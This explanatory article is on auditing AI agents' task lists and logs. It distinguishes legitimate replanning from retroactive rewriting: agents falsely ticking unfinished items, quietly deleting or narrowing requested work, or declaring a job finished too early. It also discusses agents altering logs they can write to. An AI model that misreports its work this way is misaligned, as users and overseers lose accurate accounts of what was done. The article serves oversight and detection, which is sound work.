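# Telling Legitimate Replanning from Retroactive Plan Rewriting in the Logs of AI Agents

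## Plans, task lists and logs in AI agents

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop, calling tools such as a command line or a file editor and reading the results, until it stops. On longer jobs, the agent often writes a plan, usually a checklist, and edits it as it works. Some edits are legitimate responses to new information, such as when the agent finds that a software library it meant to use does not exist, or when the user changes their mind. Other edits, made after the fact, make the plan match what the agent did or make unfinished work look finished. Someone who reads only the final plan may be unable to tell which kind of edit produced it, so judging the edits requires other records of the run and some understanding of how a run works and who writes each record.

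### The loop and the harness

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop that runs Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software builds a prompt from the user's request, instructions and a description of each available tool. The model returns either a final message for the user or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. The software runs any call the model requests, appends the result to the prompt, and sends the longer prompt back to the model. This can repeat hundreds of times before the model returns a final message.

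The harness is the software around the model. It runs the tool calls, keeps the log and displays the task list. Florida Atlantic University's *Harnesses & the Agent Loop* stresses that the model never runs anything itself; it writes a request, the harness carries it out, and the result goes back to the model as another message. Anthropic makes the same distinction in its documentation, where Claude Code (its coding product) is the harness and Claude is the model inside it.

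The loop ends when the model stops requesting tool calls and writes a closing message, which hands control back to the user. Bolin's example of such a message is "I added the architecture.md you asked for". The basic loop he describes has no separate check between the last tool call and the closing message, so this message would end the loop even if the file did not exist.

### A short session

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to make a sign-up form reject short passwords and to update the documentation. (The session is invented, but Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* goes through a similar one, in which the agent runs some failing tests, reads two files, edits one, runs the tests again and reports.) With a task list, it might go like this:

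1. The agent writes a list of three items: add the length check, add a test for it, update the documentation. All three have the status "pending".
2. It sets the length check to "in progress" and asks to read the form's source file. The harness returns the contents.
3. It edits the file and runs the test suite. An older test now fails, because that test signs up a user with a four-letter password.
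4. It marks the length check "completed" and adds a fourth item to the list: give the old test a longer password.
5. It repairs the old test, writes the new one, runs the suite again, sees everything pass, and marks both items "completed".
6. It edits the documentation, marks the last item "completed", and sends the user a message saying that the work is done.

The fourth item is a legitimate change of plan because the agent added it after seeing the failure and before doing anything about it.

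Items on an agent's task list are usually marked pending, in progress or completed. Anthropic documents the same statuses for Claude Code, where the agent can also delete an item it no longer needs. Not every agent keeps such a list. By default, Claude Code supplies its list tools only to older Claude models, because the newer ones track multi-step work without a written list.

In all these cases, the model sets the status. "Completed" is supposed to mean that the work succeeded, but it shows only that the model wrote "completed". It is a completion claim, just like a closing message that says the work is done. Such claims call for some caution. An engineer at Anthropic, writing about harnesses for long-running applications, found that agents asked to evaluate their own work tend to praise it confidently, even when a human can see that it is mediocre. He was reporting what he saw while building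 these systems, not a measured rate. The tendency was strongest for matters of taste such as visual design, but he also saw poor judgment on tasks with verifiable outcomes.

The harness keeps the log, a time-ordered record of messages, tool calls and tool results that research papers often call a trajectory or a transcript. The log also includes edits to the task list. In Claude Code, according to Anthropic's documentation, each change to the list appears in the message stream as a structured tool call. The log of the sign-up session therefore contains the original three-item list, the change that brought it to four items, and every tick, in order among the file edits and test runs. A snapshot is the full state of the list after an update, and the sequence of snapshots is the plan's history.

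The log can differ from what the model currently sees. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When a session outgrows the window, the harness typically compacts it by replacing the earlier conversation with a summary. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* warns that the summary keeps the user's requests and key pieces of code but may lose detailed instructions from early on. An agent late in a long run may therefore be editing a plan whose first version it can no longer see, which is one way a plan can come to misstate its own history without any intent to deceive. The log can still contain the original plan if the harness stored the messages it removed.

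### Who reads a task list

A task list has three kinds of reader, and a false entry harms each of them differently.

One reader of an agent's task list is the agent itself. Ji (2025), in *Context Engineering for AI Agents*, reports that a typical task for Manus, a general-purpose agent, takes around 50 tool calls, long enough for the model to drift off topic or forget earlier goals. Manus therefore keeps a to-do file and rewrites it as the work proceeds, which puts the remaining goals at the end of the context, among the text the model has read most recently. Ji reports that this worked for his team but gives no measured comparison, though the mechanism is plausible. If the agent ticks an item it hasn't finished, it loses this reminder. The user's request is still in the context, but far back, where Ji found that goals get forgotten. An item ticked by mistake may therefore never get done,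 even if nobody intended to hide anything.

The user reads the same list as a progress display. *Spring AI Agentic Patterns (Part 3)* (Tzolov, 2026) describes a list tool for Spring AI, a framework for building AI applications, and gives a sample display showing two of four tasks completed, or 50%. The code calculates this percentage by dividing the number of items marked "completed" by the length of the list. The agent can therefore raise it without doing any work. If the agent falsely marks a third item as completed, the display rises to 75%. If it instead deletes an unfinished item, the display rises to 67%, and every remaining entry is accurate. A user who sees the display but not the tool calls may then merge the code or tell a customer that the feature is ready.

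Users also have reason to care what the original plan was. Suppose a user approves a plan to repair a faulty function, and the agent later presents a list with the ticked item "work around the faulty function" as the original plan. The list describes the work accurately but misstates what the user approved. This does little harm to an agent that only needs to know what remains to be done, but it deprives the user of the chance to object to the change.

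A later session, or another agent, reads the list to find out where to resume. Every new Claude Code session starts without the conversation history of earlier ones, so anything that should carry over has to be in a file. AI Engineer (2026) describes an Anthropic set-up for large projects in which an initial agent turns the request into a progress file and a list of features, each flagged as passing its tests or not. Each later coding session begins by reading the progress so far. Anthropic built this because agents without such records did badly. ZenML's *Long-Running Agent Harness for Multi-Context Software Development* (2025) lists the problems as incomplete features, duplicated work and projects that agents declared finished too early.

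A newer model has removed some of the need for handoffs. The Anthropic engineer who wrote on harness design had been clearing the context and starting fresh agents from a written handoff, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work early as it neared its perceived context limit. This tendency largely disappeared with Claude Opus 4.5, so he stopped the resets. But his planning, coding and testing agents still passed files to one another, and people still end a session one day and continue the work in a new one the next.

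A false tick in a task list is worse for a successor than for the agent that made it, because the successor has no memory of the work. It will probably skip the item, and it may build on code that doesn't exist. It can inspect the files, but it uses the list to decide which ones to inspect. An edit can also harm a successor without leaving a false tick. Anthropic's advice on long-running scientific work is to record failed approaches in the progress file, along with why they failed, because later sessions otherwise try them again. Its sample entry records that one numerical solver could not handle a set of equations and that the agent switched to another. If the agent later shortened that entry to "use the second solver", the current plan would still be correct, but the next agent would not know why it shouldn't return to the first solver.

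### The same list from two different runs

Two runs of the sign-up task could end with the same list, which has the length check and the two test items, all ticked, and no item about documentation.

Halfway through one run, the user wrote that a colleague would handle the documentation. The agent deleted the item and continued with the tests. This is legitimate replanning, which means changing the plan for a reason available at the time, before acting on the change, and without hiding any part of the request left undone. In the other run, the user sent no such message. The agent never touched the documentation, deleted the item after its last test run, and told the user that everything on the list was complete. This is retroactive rewriting, which means editing a plan after the work so that it misstates what the agent planned or finished. The request still included the documentation, since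 an agent cannot change a request by editing its own plan.

The final lists in these two runs are identical, so they can't be used to tell the runs apart. The runs differ in when the agent edited the list, what it had seen by then, and what it didn't say. The log can contain all of this. It shows where in the sequence the deletion happened and whether a message from the user came before it.

However, a log is not always enough to distinguish legitimate replanning from retroactive rewriting. It may have gaps, and even when it is complete, the order of events doesn't always settle the question. For example, an agent that forgets its task list for an hour and then ticks three items it really did finish has also edited the plan after the work. This is late bookkeeping, which is merely untidy as long as the agent does not pass the updated list off as its original plan.

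### Three records, and which of them the agent can edit

A run leaves a plan, a log, and the files or systems the agent worked on. They differ in who writes them, and therefore in how well each can be used to check the others.

| Record | Who writes it | Can the agent change it afterwards? | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan or task list | The agent | Yes, at any time | What the agent now presents as its plan |
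| Log | The harness | Not if the harness stores it out of the agent's reach | What the agent did, received and wrote, and in what order |
| Files and systems | The agent through its tools, and anyone else with access | Yes, since changing them is the job | What exists now |

The plan is the weakest of these as evidence about the past. Its format makes some difference to how often models overwrite it. In AI Engineer's account, the Anthropic team kept the feature list as JSON, a structured data format, because their models were less likely to overwrite it than ordinary formatted text. But using JSON does not prevent a destructive edit.

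The state of the files is much better evidence of whether the work exists. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* separates the transcript of a run from its outcome. In its example, a flight-booking agent may end by saying "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether the database contains a reservation. The database doesn't show how the run unfolded, such as when the agent gave up on the booking or whether it had told anyone by then. Files also keep changing after a run. Claude Code copies each file before the agent edits it, which preserves some history, but these copies don't cover databases, deployments or other remote systems.

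The flight example bears on the log too. A log can be complete and untampered with and still contain a false sentence, because the agent wrote the sentence and the harness duly recorded it. The agent is the author of a good part of the log, namely its own messages and its tool calls, including every edit to the task list. The tool results are different. The harness records what the tool returned, and for that reason a test result in the log deserves more weight than a message about the test. (Somewhat more. The agent chooses the command, and a command that only prints "all tests passed" will return just that.)

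Where the harness keeps the log determines whether the agent can alter it afterwards. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a hosted service with an append-only log, in which new events are added at the end and earlier ones stay unchanged. The log is stored outside the sandbox, the closed-off environment where the agent runs code and edits files. Anthropic separated the two for reliability, because in an earlier design the whole session was lost if the container crashed. The separation also helps auditors, because nothing the agent does to the files in the sandbox changes the log.

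When Claude Code runs on a user's own computer, it writes the log to a plain text file under the user's home directory. The agent can run any command there that the user could, subject to the permissions the user has set, so it may be able to change the log. This is not evidence that agents tamper with their logs, but an auditor relying on such a file needs to know whether the agent had permission to write to it, as well as that the harness wrote it.

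## When an agent has good reason to change its plan

Even a complete, unaltered log will often show the agent departing from its first plan, because the agent writes that plan before reading most of the code and is likely to get some of it wrong. *Plan stability*, a 2006 paper on automated planning by Fox, Gerevini and colleagues, traces the need for a new plan to either a world that differs from what the planner expected or a change in goals.

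In coding work, these causes cover at least five triggers (the examples are invented):

- A precondition fails. The agent planned to store login sessions in Redis, a separate database server, but its test connection fails because nobody has installed one. It switches to the project's existing database.
- A step turns out to be unnecessary. The agent planned to write a function that reads dates, then finds one in the repository that already has tests. It deletes the item.
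- A dependency comes to light. The agent planned to rename a data field, then finds that the mobile app still reads the old name. It adds an item for updating the app.
- A cheaper route appears. The agent planned to correct the indentation of forty files by hand, then finds that the project has a formatter that does it with one command.
- The request changes. Halfway through, the user writes that the export only needs to produce CSV files, and the agent drops the item for Excel.

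Preconditions can also fail because of other agents' actions, which *HTN Plan Repair Algorithms Compared* (2025) lists among the causes. For example, two coding agents working in the same repository can easily interfere with each other's work.

Only the user can change the request. The other triggers change how the agent carries it out, so the agent should still do everything the user asked for or say what won't get done. Whether a change departs from the request depends on what the user specified. If the user named Redis, for example, switching to another database does, and the agent should ask first or at least report the switch.

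Some reasons for changing a plan are easier to confirm than others. A failed connection leaves an error in the log, but calling a step unnecessary is a judgment, and an agent that simply skipped the step could describe it the same way.

### Why a plan should resist change

An agent that rethought its plan after every tool result would get little use from it. The philosopher Michael Bratman built a theory of intention around this point. *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (Bratman, 1992) gives two reasons for planning ahead. Deliberation takes time, so it helps to do some of it before acting. People also need to coordinate with others and with their own later activities, which they can't do if their plans keep changing. So Bratman treats an intention as a commitment that resists reconsideration, to some extent even when new information arrives.

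How strongly an agent should resist reconsidering its plan depends on the new information. Someone who comes to believe that they can't do what they intended has to reconsider, because it is irrational to intend something while believing it can't be done. Someone who finds another reason in favour of their plan normally doesn't need to. Bratman calls information between these extremes a prima facie trigger. In his example, he has chosen the theatre over a piano concert and finds at the door that the tickets cost more than he expected, though he can still afford them. Reconsidering is worthwhile only if it would change his mind and the benefit would outweigh the effort of rethinking, including reworking any other plans he has made around the theatre.

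It can therefore be reasonable to carry out a plan that one would have dropped on reflection. Bratman defends this against Donald Davidson, who compared an intention to an "interim report" on what seems best and saw no general reason to act on it once the view behind it proves wrong. Bratman also points out that people seldom work out whether to reconsider. They rely on habits, which he judges by their long-run results, so a reasonable habit will sometimes give the wrong answer.

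In the coding examples, the agent must reconsider its plan when the connection fails. The formatter is only a prima facie trigger for reconsidering, so an agent that has already corrected thirty-eight of the forty files may reasonably finish by hand. The renamed field hardly calls for reconsideration. On Bratman's account, plans start out partial and agents fill them in as they go, so adding an item for the mobile app fills in the plan without abandoning any of it.

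Bratman writes about beliefs, which an auditor can't see, but the auditor can see the observations that reached the agent. If one of them ruled out a step and the plan still lists that step unchanged twenty tool calls later, the auditor has reason to ask why. The agent may have overlooked the observation, or it may have started doing something else without updating the plan.

### Blind, single-minded and open-minded agents

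*Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (Rao and Georgeff, 1991) expresses commitment in formal logic. BDI stands for belief, desire and intention. The paper defines three kinds of agent by when each drops an intention to bring about some result φ.

| Commitment | The agent keeps the intention until | End condition |
|---|---|---|
| Blind | it believes that it has achieved φ | BEL(φ) |
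| Single-minded | it believes that it has achieved φ, or no longer believes φ possible | BEL(φ) ∨ ¬BEL(optional ◇φ) |
| Open-minded | it believes that it has achieved φ, or no longer has φ as a goal | BEL(φ) ∨ ¬GOAL(optional ◇φ) |

Here "optional ◇φ" means that φ eventually comes true in at least one of the futures open to the agent.

A blindly committed coding agent would keep trying to reach the missing Redis server. A single-minded one would give up on Redis but would still write the Excel export after the user had cancelled it. An open-minded agent would give up on Redis too, because Rao and Georgeff require agents to believe that their goals are achievable, and it would drop the export provided that its goals follow the user's request. The single-minded agent would also keep editing the forty files by hand instead of using the formatter, because editing them by hand is still possible.

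The paper describes one mixture as particularly interesting, in which the agent is open-minded about its ends and single-minded about its means. Users of coding agents want something closer to the reverse, because the user decides the ends and the agent should be free to change the means.

Rao and Georgeff's first theorem is relevant to tasks falsely marked as completed. They assume that no agent holds an intention forever, and prove that a blindly committed agent therefore eventually believes it has achieved what it intended. To prove that it has actually done so, they also need to assume that its beliefs are true. If a task is impossible, such an agent can drop it only by falsely believing that it is done. This is a result in logic, not evidence about language models. But a task list in which "completed" is the only way to close an item puts an agent in a similar position, so it seems wise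 to let agents mark items as blocked or abandoned.

### What reconsidering costs, and what it saves

*Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) sketches an agent that balances the time spent reconsidering its plans against the risk of missing an important option. A filter screens out options that conflict with the agent's current plans, so it doesn't spend time thinking about them. An override lets a conflicting option through if it looks important enough. The agent is being cautious when an option triggers the override and it reconsiders its plan, and bold when it carries on without thinking about the option.

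"Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning" gives the example of Rosie, a robot that repairs computer equipment. Rosie sets out to fix a dead display, carrying a replacement tube. In one scenario, she finds that someone has turned the contrast off. Turning it up is so much cheaper than installing a new tube that reconsidering her plan is worthwhile. In another, she finds that the old tube is repairable and weighs repair against replacement at length, but her final choice is only slightly better and doesn't justify the delay. In a third, she ignores a spare tube that is slightly better than hers, which is worthwhile because comparing the two would have kept her from important work.

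The authors say that this last outcome does not count against a well-designed agent, even though Rosie used the inferior part. No setting of the override avoids every mistake, because a more sensitive one wastes more time on deliberation and a less sensitive one misses more improvements. An auditor should therefore expect even an agent that works as it should to make some changes of plan that gain little and to miss some improvements.

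Researchers tested this trade-off in the Tileworld, a simulated grid on which an agent carries tiles to holes while objects appear and disappear. Pollack and Ringuette (1990), in *Introducing The Tileworld*, built it to test the hypothesis that the right reasoning strategy depends largely on the environment. Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, used a simplified version with several kinds of environment to compare cautious agents, which reconsidered at every opportunity, with bold agents, which finished their current plan before reconsidering. They found that committing to existing plans could be effective. However, the original Tileworld offered little to deliberate about, since filling holes was the only goal and each hole had a fixed score.

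Martha Pollack later repeated the work in a more complex simulation, with fuel to manage, stockpiles to build, and extra points for tiles that matched the shape of their holes. *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy* reports her tests of 14 degrees of commitment at each of 11 rates of change in the environment, with 51 trials of 80,000 simulated clock ticks for each combination. The most committed agent seldom reconsidered before finishing its current plan. The least committed one stopped to weigh every change it noticed.

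The committed agents generally scored higher. The gap between the two extremes was statistically significant at every rate of change except the slowest and the fastest, though it was not enormous. It grew as the world sped up, then shrank without ever turning negative. Pollack explains this pattern by two opposing effects. In a slow world, the agent has time to think about everything, so commitment saves little. In a faster world, thinking uses up time that the agent needs for acting. In a very fast one, the agent can complete only a few tasks, so each opportunity it fails to notice hurts its score more.

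The Tileworld is artificial by design and resembles coding only loosely. A repository that only one agent is editing hardly changes by itself, so it would be at the slow end, where an agent loses little by reconsidering. But a coding agent mostly learns about things that were there all along, such as the mobile app that reads the old field name, and it may learn a lot in a few minutes early in a run. Another model call to rethink the plan then takes little time compared with an hour's work on a wrong assumption. Changing the plan takes more work later, when finished code depends on it.

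### Repairing a plan or starting again

An agent that decides to change its plan can repair the old one or write a new one from scratch. *Optimising the Stability in Plan Repair via Compilation* defines plan repair as solving a planning problem with the help of a plan that solved a similar one. Replanning from scratch starts from the current state and ignores the old plan. Researchers call the similarity between the old plan and the new one "stability", a term Fox and colleagues borrowed from control theory.

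Repair and replanning change the original plan to very different degrees. Fox and colleagues found that repair produced new plans faster and with fewer revisions. *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon* (2026) gives their figures for one set of test problems, in which repair changed 8.9% of the original plan's first-step actions and replanning changed 66.0%. It also cites their finding that as little as 15 to 20% of the original plan survived replanning. A planner that legitimately started again can therefore produce a task list that looks almost entirely new, so the size of a change is weak evidence of bad faith.

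The size of a plan change also depends on what one counts. *Replan, Repair, or Edit?* (2026), a comparison of methods for revising travel itineraries, counts changes to commitments, such as the hotel for a given city, rather than differences in the text. It also gives a revision no credit for preserving bookings in an itinerary that no longer works. Both rules also apply to task lists. Removing the documentation item changes what the user gets, but rewording "add tests" as "write unit tests" does not.

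Replanning is sometimes a better choice than repair. *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon* summarises travel-planning experiments in which repair kept 86–92% of an itinerary's content and replanning kept 57–65%. A hierarchical form of repair also succeeded at least as often as replanning, except when several disruptions were compounded and the strongest model did the replanning. A similar case in coding might be an agent that discovers both that its chosen library is abandoned and that the data format doesn't match the documentation.

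Keeping the plan stable matters more once a person has checked it, because they have to check every change. A user who approved ten steps can quickly review one replacement, but if the agent replaces all ten, the user has to review the whole plan again. They will only know to do that if the agent says it has replaced the plan.

### Replanning in language-model agents

Some language-model agents have replanning built into their control flow. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, describe a loop of planner, executor and replanner, which they call sequential planning. In a coding task it would run like this:

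1. The planner reads the request and writes an ordered list of steps.
2. The executor takes the current step and carries it out with its tools.
3. The harness returns the result, such as a file's contents or a failed test.
4. The replanner compares the result with the remaining steps. It keeps them if they still make sense and revises them if they don't.
5. The executor takes the next step, and the cycle repeats until the work is finished.

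The same model can perform all three roles. The replanner has reason to edit only the remaining steps, because new information cannot change what the agent has already done or what it had planned to do.

An agent with a predefined plan instead writes the full plan beforehand and follows it without replanning, roughly like the bold agent in the Tileworld experiments. An agent in the sequential loop is closer to the cautious agent, because it can reconsider after every step.

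Oota and colleagues tested fixed plans and step-by-step replanning on web, coding and simulated household tasks with three models. They also tested a hierarchical mode, which splits the task into subgoals for separate workers, and a search mode, which carries out several candidate plans and picks the most promising run. Search did best on the household tasks, and hierarchical planning did best on the coding tasks. The best mode sometimes differed between models on the same benchmark. When the models chose their own mode, they did worse on every benchmark than when they used the best single mode throughout. They apparently could not tell reliably which tasks called for replanning.

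### When following the plan does harm

*From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of whether following a plan helps coding agents. It analyses 21,120 logs from SWE-agent, a harness for fixing software bugs, running GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Devstral-small. Most of the runs attempted 497 real GitHub issues from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. The plan came from the harness's instructions and the agents couldn't edit it, so the study measures how closely agents follow a plan they are given and doesn't show how often they rewrite their own plans.

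The standard plan has four phases. The agent navigates the code to find the bug, reproduces the bug with a new test, patches the code, and validates the patch. The researchers ran each model under eight settings:

- the standard plan
- no plan at all
- the plan without reproduction
- the plan without validation
- the plan with runs of the project's existing tests added at the start and the end
- the plan with a final summary of changes added
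- the plan with patching moved ahead of reproduction
- the standard plan repeated to the agent every five steps

To measure compliance, a program assigned each action in the log to a phase. Two authors labelled 320 actions by hand without seeing the program's labels, and the three sets of labels agreed almost perfectly. The overall score is the cube root of the product of three fractions. Phase compliance is the share of planned phases that occur. Order compliance is the share whose first occurrences come in the planned order. Phase fidelity is the number of planned phases divided by the number of distinct phases, planned or observed, so it falls when the agent enters a phase outside the plan.

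Suppose an agent finds a bug, patches it, validates the patch with a new test and also runs the project's existing tests, but never reproduces the bug. It scores 3/4 for phases, 3/4 for order and 4/5 for fidelity, or about 0.77 overall. If the bug was obvious from the issue report, this may have been the best way to fix it.

GPT-5 mini often behaved similarly, skipping reproduction on easier issues and following the plan more closely on harder ones. As a result, its failed runs scored slightly higher on compliance than its successful ones, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. For Devstral-small and DeepSeek-R1, successful runs were significantly more compliant than failed ones. DeepSeek-V3 showed no clear relationship between compliance and success.

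All four models resolved fewer issues without the standard plan. The two DeepSeek models had the largest drops, often going straight from navigation to a patch. But every model also resolved some issues only without the plan, from 11 for DeepSeek-R1 to 34 for GPT-5 mini. After the researchers allowed for random variation between runs, 4 to 16 of these issues per model remained. In the ones they inspected, the plan required the agent to reproduce the bug, and the agent wrote a faulty test, then kept changing its patch to pass that test. Without the plan, it skipped the test and wrote a correct patch. The researchers caution that some of these fixes may have been in the models' training data.

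Agents did worse overall with a plan that left out a phase than with no plan. This seems to be partly because an incomplete plan makes agents less likely to take useful steps they would take on their own. Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini reproduced bugs more consistently with no plan than with a plan that left out only reproduction, and both resolved notably fewer issues with the incomplete plan. GPT-5 mini also did much worse when the plan left out validation, which it relied on to catch bad patches.

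The headline finding does not hold equally for every model. DeepSeek-V3 did only slightly worse without validation. DeepSeek-R1's results fell sharply, but in 349 runs under the plan without reproduction, it wrote tool calls in the wrong format until the run ended. Those runs show a failure to use the harness correctly and provide little evidence about the merits of the plan.

Adding sensible steps to the plan could also hurt results. When the plan called for running existing tests at the start, DeepSeek-V3 tended to concentrate on setting up the test environment and resolved fewer issues. Devstral-small mostly reproduced bugs before patching them, even when the plan reversed that order. An auditor with only the instructed plan would mark this as a violation, though reproducing a bug before fixing it is ordinary good practice.

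Repeating the standard plan every five steps raised success for all four models. This is some evidence for the idea behind Manus's to-do file, which keeps goals in recent text. But the reminders improved compliance only for DeepSeek-V3 and left it about the same for the other three.

All four models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may handle poor plans better. On a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, compliance was 13% lower on average, but that check used only 31 issues.

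Liu and colleagues conclude that developers should use compliance as a signal rather than maximise it, since agents may productively adapt a plan to the task. They suggest that a harness could monitor compliance during a run and send a reminder or refine the plan when a harmful deviation appears. Somebody still has to decide which deviations are harmful. An agent that skips reproducing the bug because the issue report already identifies the faulty line gets the same compliance score as one that skips that step and patches the wrong function.

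## Tests that separate a revision from a rewriting

A compliance score compares an agent's actions with one fixed plan, so it is of little help once the agent starts editing the plan. An auditor then has to judge the edits too. Five questions that follow from the definitions of legitimate replanning and retroactive rewriting help organise the evidence for this, though they are not a validated scale.

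### Five questions to ask of an edit

1. Did a relevant observation come before the edit? If an agent removes Redis from its plan just after a connection to Redis failed, it had a reason available at the time. If nothing relevant came first, the agent may have had second thoughts about something it already knew, or it may have been adjusting the plan to fit its own earlier actions. The observation has to bear on the item. A failed password test is no reason to drop the documentation.

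2. Did the edit come before the action it describes? If so, the plan could have guided the work. If not, the edit describes work already done. It may be perfectly accurate, but the agent shouldn't present it as the plan it followed. Deletions are harder to place, because leaving something undone has no timestamp. It helps to look at whether the agent deleted the item in the middle of the work or just before declaring the job finished.

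3. Does the new plan still cover the request, or say what it drops? The auditor should compare the plan with the user's own words, because the first plan may already have left something out. If the list covers the request or names the gap, the user can object. If it does neither, the user is still expecting work that no longer appears on the list.

4. Can a reader see the old version and the reason for the change? If so, they can judge the reason for themselves, even if it is a poor one. If not, they have to take the current list on trust. The answer depends on the reader. An auditor with the full log can usually find the old version, while a user watching a progress display usually can't.

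5. Are the completion claims true? If one is false, the list misstates what the agent finished, however good the reasons for the edit. If they are all true, the list may still be missing an item.

No single test is enough to separate a revision from a rewriting. An agent that sees a test fail and then deletes the item "make all tests pass" has responded to a relevant observation, but the edit hides a failure. An auditor who looked only at timing might clear that agent and condemn one that ticked three finished items an hour late. Checking only whether the list covers the request would miss items falsely ticked as done. Checking only the ticks would miss deletions, as in the sign-up example, where the agent quietly removed the documentation item and every remaining entry was true. Even a full version history isn't enough, because an agent can keep every old version and still give a false reason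 for a change, such as that the user no longer wanted documentation.

### Four cases

Together, the answers separate four cases, one of which has two forms. "Either" means that the answer doesn't decide the case.

| Case | Relevant observation first? | Edit before the action? | Request covered, or gap stated? | Old version and reason visible? | Completion claims true? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate replanning | Usually | Yes | Yes | Preferably | Yes |
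| Late bookkeeping | Either | No | Yes | Preferably, and never misstated | Yes |
| Silent deviation | Either | There is no edit | Either | Old plan yes, reason often no | Either |
| Retroactive rewriting that changes what was planned | Either | No | Either | No | Either |
| Retroactive rewriting that marks unfinished work complete | Either | No | Often no | Either | No |

The same work can fall into three of these cases, depending on what the agent does with the list afterwards. Suppose the agent planned to repair a faulty function but worked around it instead. If it leaves the list unchanged, this is silent deviation, much like what happened in the study by Liu and colleagues when agents skipped a phase of their instructed plan. If it adds a note saying that it used a workaround instead of the planned repair, this is late bookkeeping. If it replaces "repair the function" with "work around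 the function", ticks the new item and presents the list as its original plan, this is retroactive rewriting.

That example changes the record of what was planned. The other form, marking unfinished work complete, misstates what has been done. An auditor needs earlier snapshots of the plan to detect the first, and tool results or the files themselves to detect the second. A single edit can do both, as when the documentation item was deleted after the work ended, which removed it from the visible plan and made the list look finished.

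An agent can leave its plan unedited and still falsely say in its closing message that everything is done. A study that counts false completion claims therefore doesn't measure how often agents rewrite their plans.

### Hard cases

Some edits give mixed answers. The examples here are invented, but each is easy to imagine in an ordinary coding session.

Suppose an agent spends an hour finishing five items without updating its list, then ticks all five just before its closing message. This is late bookkeeping, since the claims are true and nothing is missing, but it still causes problems. A user watching the display saw no progress during that hour, and if the session had crashed, a successor might have repeated all five items. An auditor also can't tell from the tick times when the agent did the work, so they have to find evidence for each item separately. When an agent ticks items in a batch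 like this, an auditor can easily overlook a false tick among the true ones.

Splitting an item can make a deletion look smaller than it is. Suppose the user asked for CSV and Excel exports, and the agent's list has one item covering both. The agent splits the item in two, which is ordinary planning. Later it finds the Excel export difficult, deletes that item and ticks the other. An auditor who compares each snapshot only with the previous one sees a reasonable split and then the removal of one small item. Comparing the final list with the request shows that the Excel export is missing. The deletion is legitimate replanning if the agent made it because it had no working Excel library and told the user so. If it said nothing, it was hiding that it had dropped part of the request.

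Rewording an item can hide unfinished work without changing the length of the list. Suppose an agent that planned to "test all payment methods" tests only card payments, changes the item to "test card payments" and ticks it. The tick is accurate for the new wording, so a useful check is whether the work would also have satisfied the old wording. Testing only card payments would not, so the agent has narrowed the item. An agent that changes "add tests" to "write unit tests" and then writes them has satisfied both wordings. If the user asked for all payment methods, the agent that tested only card payments has left part of the request undone. If the user asked only for card payments, the agent has done what the user asked, but the list still misstates what it originally planned.

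Sometimes an agent edits its plan one call before acting, with no new observation in between. For example, it changes "store sessions in Redis" to "store sessions in the database", and its next call writes the database code. The edit does come before the action, and the agent may have noticed something in a file it read much earlier, which counts as a reason available at the time. It may also have already chosen the database and updated the plan only to announce the choice. The auditor can't tell which happened from the log. If the plan still covers the request, a single such edit does little harm, and the auditor can record it as replanning for an unknown reason. Constant edits of this kind matter more, because an agent that always edits its plan one call ahead would pass every timing check even though the plan never constrained what it did.

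A final message can correct a list that is out of date. This is harmless if the list still shows finished work as pending. If the list shows the documentation as completed and the final message admits that it isn't, the agent has told the user the truth and can't fairly be accused of concealing the gap, but anyone who reads only the list is still misled. In its policy statement on deception, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 1983) warns that correct details in the body of an advertisement may not undo a false headline, since a sensible reader might look no further. The agent should therefore correct the list as well, particularly if a later session will resume from it.

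Finally, the agent may find that an item is already satisfied. For example, it might plan to write a function that reads dates, find one in the repository and tick the item. The tick is fine if the item describes a result, such as "the app can read dates". If the item says "write a date reader", the tick implies work that the agent didn't do, and a short note or a deletion with a reason would be clearer. Either way, the log should show the agent finding the function before it ticked the item, and preferably running the function's tests. Otherwise, the auditor can't tell whether the agent found the function or skipped the item and guessed that it was satisfied.

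### Intent and the word "deception"

Even if an edit fails several of these tests, the agent may not have meant to deceive anyone. The agent may have lost its original plan when the harness compacted the conversation, or misread the result of a test it ran. Retroactive rewriting, as defined here, includes both mistakes and deliberate changes, because both leave the reader with the same false account.

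Whether this counts as deception depends partly on which definition one uses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* gives the traditional definition as intentionally causing someone to have a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. Some philosophers accept that a person can deceive by accident, but many others don't, and use "mislead" for causing false beliefs with or without intent. On either view, a true list can still be deceptive, since a person can deceive by omitting something or by making a true statement that implies a falsehood.

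The case for requiring intent is that the word "deception" would otherwise cover systems that plainly aren't trying to mislead anyone. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, imagines a system that tosses one coin to decide whether to trade on insider information and another to decide whether to admit this to the user. A quarter of the time, it trades and doesn't admit it. Someone who looked only at those runs could call the system deceitful, although it never chose a false report for its effect on the user. Similarly, *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), which discusses research on AI scheming, argues that an agent deceives only if it gives false information while privately keeping an accurate picture of the facts. An agent that wrongly believes it has updated the documentation doesn't meet that condition.

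Requiring intent also keeps the word tied to what people fear. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) describes strategic deception as inherently a matter of beliefs and intentions. But it adds that these are harder to attribute to language models than to people or animals, partly because context easily changes what a model appears to believe, and models readily treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role.

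This difficulty is the main argument for leaving intent out. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) leaves it out because researchers still disagree about whether it is useful to attribute intentions to these models. Its functional definition, borrowed from the study of animal behaviour, treats deception as a misrepresentation that can cause some behaviour in the recipient, typically to the deceiver's benefit. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) also adopts a functional definition and calls intention the central dispute in defining deception.

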